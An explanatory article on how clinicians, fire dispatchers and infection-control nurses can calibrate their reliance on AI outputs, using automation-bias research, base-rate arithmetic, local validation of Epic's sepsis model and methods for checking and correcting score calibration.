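# When physicians, fire managers and infection-control nurses should rely on an AI system's output

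## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Physicians, wildfire managers and infection-control nurses now work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce a suggested diagnosis, an alert, a label or a probability for the case in front of them. The practitioner who receives this output, here called the operator, can act on it, check it or set it aside. Researchers who study people and automation hold that an operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should rise and fall with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. This is difficult because the operator usually has to decide before anyone knows whether the output is right.

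The following three cases are invented but ordinary. A physician in an emergency department sees a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. She suspects pneumonia, but the diagnostic software suggests a clot in the lung. A dispatcher at a fire agency receives a smoke alert from a camera on a ridge. The still image shows a pale smear that might be smoke, dust or low cloud. An infection-control nurse, whose job includes counting hospital-acquired infections, opens a record automatically labelled "no infection", although the chart shows a fever on the fourth day. The physician could order a scan, the dispatcher could turn a second camera on the ridge, and the nurse could read the whole chart. These checks take time away from other cases, so nobody can run them on every output.

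### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator who acts on a system's output is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

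An operator's reliance on an AI system depends on trust, but also on workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill. The physician may distrust the software and still order the scan, because a missed clot can kill. Even if the dispatcher trusts the cameras, there may be no crew free to send. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system that produced it.

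Stated trust can also differ from reliance when researchers measure both. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, and in the one that deliberately exposed participants to AI errors, reliance fell by less than stated trust did. That is a single experiment, but other work also suggests caution about trust ratings. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate AI assessments of skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and the participants struggled to tell the three apart. A hospital that wants to know how much its staff rely on a new system therefore has to count what they do with its outputs, because a trust survey measures their attitude.

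### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. For the dispatcher the combinations look like this:

| | Dispatcher accepts the alert | Dispatcher rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is right** | Correct reliance: a crew reaches a real fire | Under-reliance: he takes a real fire for dust and closes the alert |
| **Alert is wrong** | Automation bias, if he could have caught the error: a crew drives out to a dust cloud | Correct rejection: he checks a second camera, sees dust and closes the alert |

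Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. Automation bias means accepting a wrong output that the operator could have rejected, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Accepting a wrong output is not automation bias if the operator had no way to tell it was wrong. For example, if a dispatcher sent a crew to a false alarm when the second camera was down and the image looked exactly like smoke, the decision was reasonable, and retraining the dispatcher would not help.

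Mosier and colleagues, whose definition of automation bias is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, called its two forms errors of commission and errors of omission. Errors of commission are the more familiar kind. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted false automated readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because there is no wrong alert to point to afterwards. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants without software, apparently because they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. The same software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it worked correctly, so removing it would also have done harm.

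The nurse with the "no infection" label is at risk of an omission of this sort. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine classes a case as normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that hospitals often bring in AI tools to lighten the workload, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing the outputs less carefully.

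### Two rates that describe an operator

Everyone misjudges a case now and then, so one outcome tells us little about an operator. Two rates, measured over many cases, are more useful: how often the operator accepts correct advice, and how often they accept wrong advice. Both rates are 100% for someone who accepts everything and 0% for someone who rejects everything, and neither person is judging the outputs. Operators show that they can tell good advice from bad only if they accept correct advice more often than wrong advice.

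Accuracy alone does not show whether an operator trusts an AI system too much. If the system is right nine times in ten, an operator who accepts every output will also be right nine times in ten, and a department that looks only at final decisions may mistake them for an excellent user.

Agreement is also a poor guide to reliance. If the physician had suspected a clot before she saw the software's suggestion, nobody could tell from her agreement whether she relied on it. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask participants for their own judgement, show them the advice, and then look at the cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

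*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI was right and people had first answered wrongly, they switched to the right answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had first answered correctly, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

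These averages imply that in 1,000 cases the AI would correctly contradict the person in about 210 and wrongly do so in about 130. People would correct themselves in about 71 of the 210 and stay wrong in about 139. They would give up a right answer in about 26 of the 130. They would thus lose roughly five times as many correct decisions by rejecting correct advice as by following wrong advice. This result is notable because discussions of AI in medicine tend to focus on automation bias, but the averages mix lay people with specialists and come from systems that were right 77% of the time.

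Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how the two rates feed into the result:

$$A = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,H$$

Here *A* is the share of final decisions that are correct, and *p<sub>H</sub>* and *p<sub>AI</sub>* are the shares that the person and the system get right on their own. *H* is the rate at which the person accepts correct advice that contradicts their own answer, and *F* is the same rate for wrong advice. The formula assumes that the person and the system err independently and that the person keeps their answer when the system agrees with it.

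Suppose that a person working alone is right 70% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time. The system will be right and the person wrong in 27% of cases (0.3 × 0.9), and the reverse will be true in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so the person should lean towards accepting the system's answer when they disagree. If the person is right 90% of the time and the system 70%, the percentages are reversed, and the person should need a good reason to give way. An experienced physician and a new one can therefore both be right to treat the same software differently.

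An operator who becomes more willing to take advice will accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, without getting any better at telling them apart. A display can have the same effect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessment of each source. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change what people decided. A rise in acceptance after a redesign or a training day is therefore weak evidence of better judgement until someone has checked whether people are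 also accepting more wrong outputs.

Most of this research studied people with no professional stake in the task. Lay users or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The two rates are a sound way to describe a nurse or a dispatcher, but the values measured in crowd workers may not apply to these professionals.

### Why the same alert deserves more belief in one place than in another

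How readily an operator should accept an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases the system checks where they work. Sensitivity and specificity usually describe the system itself. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. An operator who has just received an alert also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true.

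In this example with invented numbers, a hospital runs the same infection classifier in two units, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both. Infections appear in 2% of patient records in unit A and 20% in unit B.

| Per 1,000 records (invented numbers) | Unit A, base rate 2% | Unit B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Records with an infection | 20 | 200 |
| True alerts (90% of these) | 18 | 180 |
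| Records without an infection | 980 | 800 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 18 of 116, or 16% | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| Share of silent records that hide an infection | 2 of 884, or 0.2% | 20 of 740, or 2.7% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both units, handling 900 of the 1,000 records correctly in each. Yet a nurse who records every alert as an infection will be wrong about five times out of six in unit A and less than one time in three in unit B. Unit A has so many healthy records that the 98 false alerts from those 980 records far outnumber the 18 true alerts from the 20 infected ones. For 69% of unit A's alerts to be true, as in unit B, the classifier could raise only 8 false alerts among the 980 healthy records, which would require a specificity of about 99.2%.

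Alerts are less reliable in unit A than in unit B, but the absence of an alert is more reliable. About one in 440 records without an alert involves an infection in unit A, compared with one in 37 in unit B. The nurse in unit A should therefore doubt the alerts but can mostly skip the records without them. The nurse in unit B can trust the alerts more but has more reason to check a sample of the records without them.

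The alerts in unit A are still useful. An alert there raises the chance of infection from 2% to 16%, which is enough to justify opening the chart, but not recording an infection without checking it. A dispatcher might well send someone to look on a 16% chance of fire in a dry August, because a missed fire does far more harm than a wasted drive. But the same software can deserve belief in one place and not in another, and an operator can't tell which from a brochure that gives only sensitivity and specificity. Those two figures may also change when a system moves to a new site, so sites need to test it on their own cases.

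### Where the idea of calibrated trust comes from

The idea of calibrated trust is older than current AI. Lee and See formulated it as most researchers now use it, and credited the notion of calibration to earlier work, including Muir's 1987 paper on trust between people and machines. Their examples came from industry and transport. Pilots who trusted their Airbus A320's autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

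Lee and See argue that trusting a system beyond what it can do leads people to misuse it, while trusting it too little leads them to leave it unused. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. On this view, increasing trust is not a sensible goal in itself, although vendors and managers often frame the problem of adoption that way.

Trust that matches a system's capability on average is not enough, and Lee and See added two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A nurse who moves between units A and B and trusts their alerts equally has poor resolution, even if her overall trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, and the term here has nothing to do with false alerts. A dispatcher may have good reason to trust a camera system on clear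 afternoons and to doubt it in fog, or whenever the image is unlike anything in the system's training data.

Calibrated trust is easy to confuse with calibrated probability. A probability score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive. This is a property of the system's output, and an operator can still trust a well-calibrated score too much or too little.

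### Whether calibrated trust is too narrow an aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the focus on trusting an AI system the right amount leaves out most of what makes a decision hard. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct and the trust in it well placed, but the hiker's real problem was getting through the storm safely, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

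Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known even if their probabilities are not, and large-world problems, where the goals and options are unclear. Calibrating trust requires a fixed standard for judging whether an output is correct. They accept that small-world problems meet this requirement, but contend that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to medicine, law and finance without checking whether problems there meet it too. They also contend that the framing of a decision built into a tool may differ greatly from its user's.

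The work of the three professions includes both kinds of question. Whether a record meets written criteria for an infection is close to a small-world question, and so is whether a smear on a camera image is smoke. Whether to send the last available crew to that smoke while two other fires are burning is not, and neither is how to treat a frail patient who wants above all to go home. For decisions like these, there is no reference standard for judging an AI recommendation right or wrong on the day.

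Even so, an operator with an output on the screen must decide what to do with it. AHRQ describes clinical work shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, which the clinician can accept, reject or revise. Benk and Sokol themselves class accept-or-reject decisions as supervisory control, the industrial setting where the idea of calibrated trust originated. As long as software gives operators outputs to accept or reject, they need to know how far to believe those outputs, even with a better general account of decision-making.

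The objection does mean that an operator should ask what question the system's output answers before accepting it. A smoke detector's output is evidence about whether there is smoke. A dispatcher who treats it as an answer to whether to send a crew lets the system make a decision it lacks the information to make. He can be right to believe the alert and also to keep the crew where it is.

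## Checking a system on local cases before anyone relies on it

A hospital or fire agency can learn how far to trust an AI system by running it on its own cases and comparing the outputs with what happened. Researchers call this local validation, and the history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why it is worthwhile. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills, and updates the score several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time independent researchers reported that it performed far worse than Epic had claimed.

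### Write down the intended use

Before anyone sees a result, the site should write down who will receive the output, what decision it should inform, and which cases the system will score. The intended use should be specific enough to test, such as "prompting a ward nurse to examine an adult patient within 30 minutes" rather than "supporting sepsis care."

Exclusions can cover a large share of the cases that matter. For the second version of its model, Epic recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour in hospital until the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this advice at four US health systems and had to leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases. Staff had no reliable score for those patients.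 A dispatcher's cameras may have similar exclusions, such as fog, darkness or ridges beyond a certain distance.

### Read the developer's documentation

The documentation should explain where the developer's cases came from, how the developer decided which were positive, and when the system produced each score relative to the event, because an accuracy figure means little without these details.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and measured an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation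 of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. The model caught the other 843 cases, but clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of them.

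In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh objected that this measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, though he did not think Epic had miscalculated. Clinicians miss some cases. A physician reading a vendor's accuracy report should check how it defines a positive case before looking at the accuracy figure.

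### Check whether the score draws on treatment already begun

Suppose a physician suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's risk score for the patient at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 11:00 will record 45 minutes' warning from the model, although the physician already suspected sepsis when the score rose. This problem is called label leakage, and it means that the system's apparent accuracy comes partly from traces of what clinicians have already concluded.

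In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, repeating the evaluation with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of alerts that were true | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
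| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert that was correct 5% of the time gave the clinician almost no information. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because the model had less data early in a stay. The signs of treatment were also only proxies for suspicion of sepsis, because a physician can order fluids or a lactate test, which measures a by-product of poor oxygen supply, for other reasons.

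An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits to patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss one favourable study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They caution that the study's researchers identified patients from billing codes and that staff watching for sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases. An alert might still help a team that already suspects sepsis to act faster, but a hospital would need to test for that benefit separately from early warning.

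Buyers can ask the developer whether the inputs include orders or treatments, and can recalculate the results using only the scores that came before the first order. Fire agencies should also check timing, and should not count a camera alert as early detection if it arrives after a caller has reported the fire.

### Find out which version the published figures describe

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and allowed hospitals to adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems, where the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores produced before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the range for the new version was still 0.80 to 0.90. Leakage from clinicians' own suspicions therefore seems to explain much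 less of the new version's performance than of the original's.

Most of the system's alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The threshold needed to reach 60% varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60% of its sepsis cases.

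More than 100 organisations were still running the original version in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. The older evaluations are the relevant ones for those hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the original version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

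The second version's results may be somewhat too high, because all four health systems had the alerts switched on. An alert can prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. A site can avoid the problem by testing the system before switching its alerts on.

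### Run the system silently and judge the cases independently

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases, but nobody who handles those cases sees the scores. The scores therefore cannot influence decisions or the outcomes the site later compares them with. The trial also exposes practical faults that a test on tidy historical data can hide, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software an hour late.

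Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial of Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. They first trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's patient encounters from 2023. Between March and August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, and the team stored the results where clinicians couldn't see them. The trial covered 198,494 encounters.

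They then needed a reference standard, a method of deciding which patients really had sepsis. It has to be independent of the system, so whoever reviews a record should not know the system's score, which may sway them. Sepsis has several official definitions, so Dutta and colleagues used three.

| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
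| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row covers the same patients and scores, but more than twice as many cases met the loosest definition of sepsis as met the strictest. The share of alerts that were true ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%. It was higher under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, despite a lower AUROC, because more patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

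The choice of sepsis definition should depend on how the system will be used. A hospital that wants earlier treatment, for instance, has reason to be wary of Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 two hours ahead could therefore still alert staff, on average, five hours after clinicians would have recommended treatment.

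Dutta and colleagues also repeated the leakage test. Under Sepsis-3, removing the scores that followed an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference, but removing those that followed a lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They concluded that performance before treatment had not significantly degraded, and a second measure, which gives more weight to false alerts, improved. But a hospital where physicians order lactate tests at the first suspicion of sepsis should consider that drop in AUROC before expecting much early warning.

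### Examine subgroups, alert volume and calibration

An overall figure can hide a unit where the system works badly. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder to tell apart. Sites should also compare patients by age, sex and ethnicity. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that differences in performance between such groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each. For a fire agency, the natural subgroups are individual cameras, seasons and times of day.

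Staff cannot respond to every alert if there are too many. The model at Mass General Brigham, with its threshold set at 9, caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21.2% of all encounters. That is roughly 250 newly flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have sepsis. Repeated alerts for the same patient would add to the load. Software can silence repeats for a few hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

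The site should also check calibration by grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many in each group turned out positive. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from this model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. No more than half of the alerts were true, however high they set the threshold.

### Make sure there are enough positive cases

A trial with thousands of records can still contain very few infections or fires, and only these positive cases can reveal how often the system misses one. Suppose that it misses none of them. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no miss among *n* positives is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

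$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If a system misses none of 30 positives, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The table applies the formula to units A and B from the earlier infection example, where 2% and 20% of records, respectively, contained an infection.

| Positives, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as | Records needed in unit A | Records needed in unit B |
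|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 | 50 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 | 150 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 | 1,500 |

If the system misses some cases, the upper bound on its true miss rate rises quickly. Three misses among 30 positive cases give an observed miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%.

The same limit applies within each subgroup. Mass General Brigham's trial covered almost 200,000 encounters, but the category for multiracial patients and smaller ethnic groups contained only 10 sepsis cases under SEP-1. Even if the system had identified all 10, its true miss rate for that group could still have been 26%.

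A unit with few infections can save time by adding known positives from earlier years to its test cases. This helps to measure misses, but the share of alerts that are correct will be higher than on the ward, because infections are more common in the test cases. Old positives also tend to be the obvious ones, since somebody found them. With or without added positives, reviewers need to read a random sample of the records without alerts, because they can't find misses by checking only the alerts.

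### What developers have to disclose

Two sets of US federal rules affect what the developer of a health care system tells its buyers. The first concerns medical devices. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration reissued on January 29, the agency explains which decision-support software escapes regulation as a device. The software must meet four criteria set by a 2016 law:

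- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the required inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. They should also show the health professional relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These recommendations are not binding, but a physician can use them as a list of questions to ask any vendor.

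AI that reads a chest scan fails the first criterion and remains a device, so it is subject to the FDA's device requirements, which in some cases include review before sale. In separate draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that labelling for AI-enabled devices cover the model's data, performance and limitations.

The second set of rules concerns electronic health records. A final rule from ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, requires developers of certified records to supply information, often called a model card, about how the makers of each included predictive tool developed, trained and validated it. A hospital that buys a separate tool from another company cannot count on this rule for that information.

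The duty may not last. ASTP/ONC, the same office under its new name, proposed dropping the model card entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule of December 29, 2025. It took comments until February 27, 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The requirement would end on the day the final rule is published, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Hospitals should check whether the requirement has ended before citing it to a vendor. Either way, they can write the same disclosures into the contract.

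Neither set of rules covers wildfire tools such as smoke cameras and fire-spread models, which are not medical devices or parts of a health record. Other laws may apply in some places, but a fire agency should assume that its supplier owes it only what the contract specifies.

### Set written conditions of use

The last step is to turn the trial results into written conditions for use. A hospital's conditions would specify the units that may use the system, the version, the alert threshold, the person who responds to an alert, and the results that would lead the hospital to switch the system off. The University of Michigan's hospital faced that last decision in April 2020, when it paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

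Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a useful form for such conditions. The developer makes explicit promises about how reliable the system is, which cases it covers and how it behaves on unfamiliar ones. For each promise, the parties agree what evidence would support it, who will verify that evidence and what counts as a breach. Kelly has in mind a professional agreement and does not address legal liability, but a fire agency could put the same elements into a purchase contract. It could ask for:

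- results from its own cameras on fires already in its records, including the time between each alert and the first phone report
- the number of false alerts per camera per day, separated by season and time of day
- access to all images and scores, including those that did not trigger an alert, so that it can count the misses itself
- a silent trial through part of a fire season before it accepts the system
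- notice of every software update, with time to repeat the tests

The contract should put a number on each of the supplier's promises and state what happens if the system falls short. For example, if the supplier claims its system detects 90% of daytime fires within ten miles, the contract should state who will count the fires, how many they must count before judging the claim, and what the agency may do if the system detects only 70%.

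## Reading the confidence attached to a single output

Written conditions apply to a whole system, but operators receive its outputs one at a time. Many outputs come with a number, such as an 8% risk of a blood clot or 92% confidence that a record shows no infection. How an operator should use the number depends on how often similar scores have proved right locally and on the stakes of the decision.

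### What a score means

Of every 100 patients who receive a calibrated score of 8%, about eight have a clot, but the physician can't tell from the score which eight. The score also reflects only the information the system received. If the physician has noticed a swollen leg that nobody entered in the record, this patient's risk is higher than 8%.

A high score does not show that the system was trained on similar cases, so some software checks separately for unfamiliar inputs. Some scores, like those of Epic's sepsis model, are not probabilities.

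### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a site sorts cases with known outcomes, such as those from a silent trial, into bins by score. It then compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that turned out positive. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients:

| Score range | Patients | Average score | Patients with an infection | Observed rate | Gap (percentage points) |
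|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 4% | 12 | 2% | 2 |
| 10–30% | 250 | 18% | 25 | 10% | 8 |
| 30–60% | 100 | 44% | 30 | 30% | 14 |
| 60–100% | 50 | 78% | 31 | 62% | 16 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score of each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here all the points lie below it, so the system overstates the risk at every level.

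Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

In the example, this gives 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.05 × 16 = 5.4 percentage points, an ECE of 0.054. When a system reports confidence in its chosen label instead of the risk of an event, the observed rate is the share of labels that were correct.

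A low ECE can be misleading. The 600 low-risk patients count so heavily in the average above that they hide a gap of 16 points among the patients with the highest scores. ECE also changes with the choice of bins and does not show whether scores are too high or too low. A system that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 9.8%, the overall infection rate, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for deciding whom to examine. Kelly notes that many such measures have no accepted pass mark and suggests hospitals watch for a significant rise from the value measured at deployment.

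### Correcting miscalibrated scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can reduce its measured error by making it more confident.

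A developer can often correct the scores without retraining the model. Platt scaling takes the model's raw output *z*, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds, and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to cases with known outcomes:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The result *q* is the corrected probability. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides *z* by a single number *T*. With *T* = 2, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%. In one test by Guo and colleagues, on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut a network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

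Temperature scaling suits a system whose scores are too extreme in both directions, but not one that overstates a rare risk, because a *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. A *T* of 2, for instance, would turn 8% into 23%. Platt scaling can lower all the scores together. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.03, 8% becomes 3%. Neither method changes how the system ranks patients, provided that *a* and *T* are positive. Both depend on future cases resembling those used for the correction, so a site should fit them to its own records and test the result on records not used for fitting.

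### Deciding when a score is high enough to act

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not tell the operator what to do. That depends on two further quantities: *C*, the cost of acting when there was no need, and *B*, the benefit of acting when there was. If the probability that action is needed is *p*, the expected gain from acting, compared with not acting, is

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

This is positive when

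$$p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Suppose the physician judges that scanning a patient who has a clot does 19 times as much good as an unnecessary scan does harm. The threshold for scanning is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so a score of 8% favours scanning. But if only 3% of local patients with that score have a clot, not scanning is the better choice. With the harm of an unnecessary scan (*C*) set at 1, scanning 100 such patients would bring a net gain of 60 if eight had clots (8 × 19 − 92) and a net loss of 40 if three did (3 × 19 − 97).

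Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. A physician who sees a score of 60% should order the scan even if the true rate is 40%. A site that acts at 5% should use narrow bins around that figure, since the bin from 0 to 10% in the earlier table mixes patients on both sides of it. The site also needs enough cases. Among 200 patients scored at about 8%, it would expect around 16 clots if the score were right and six if the true rate were 3%. Among 30 patients, it would expect two or three clots at 8% and one at 3%, which is too small a difference to show which rate is right.

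Each possible action has its own threshold. Turning a second camera takes a dispatcher a few seconds, so a very small chance of fire justifies it. Sending a crew uses far more resources, so it requires a higher chance, especially when another fire may need the crew. Even a confident label can call for a check. If an infection classifier is 92% confident that a record shows no infection, the remaining risk is 8%, so a nurse whose threshold for opening a chart is 5% should open that one.

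### Uncertainty that more information can reduce

A single probability, such as 50%, does not show whether the system learned from thousands of similar patients, half of whom had the condition, or saw so few that it has little basis for any estimate. More data would reduce the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the first, called aleatoric, which is inherent in the case.

Operators can't retrain the system, but they can often find out more about the case. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer screening model that wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man. Their method traced just over half of the uncertainty in the prediction to one entry, "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the case said that a yes-or-no answer wasn't enough and that they needed to know how much the man smoked. A physician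 could ask him, but the model has no field for the answer, so she would have to weigh it herself.

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a model's behaviour from uncertainty in the genetic evidence. For many rare variants, laboratories have not established what the variant does, or published findings conflict. A better language model would retrieve the same incomplete evidence, so a physician needs laboratory work or expert review before treating the variant as a cause of disease.

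In other cases, nothing available today would settle the question, as when a physician wants to know whether a patient with a mild infection will worsen overnight. The physician then has to decide based on the odds and prepare for both outcomes, perhaps by ordering another examination in two hours. When an output is uncertain, operators should look for more information before deciding if something they could learn in time would move the probability across the action threshold. Otherwise, further checking only causes delay.

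### Conformal prediction

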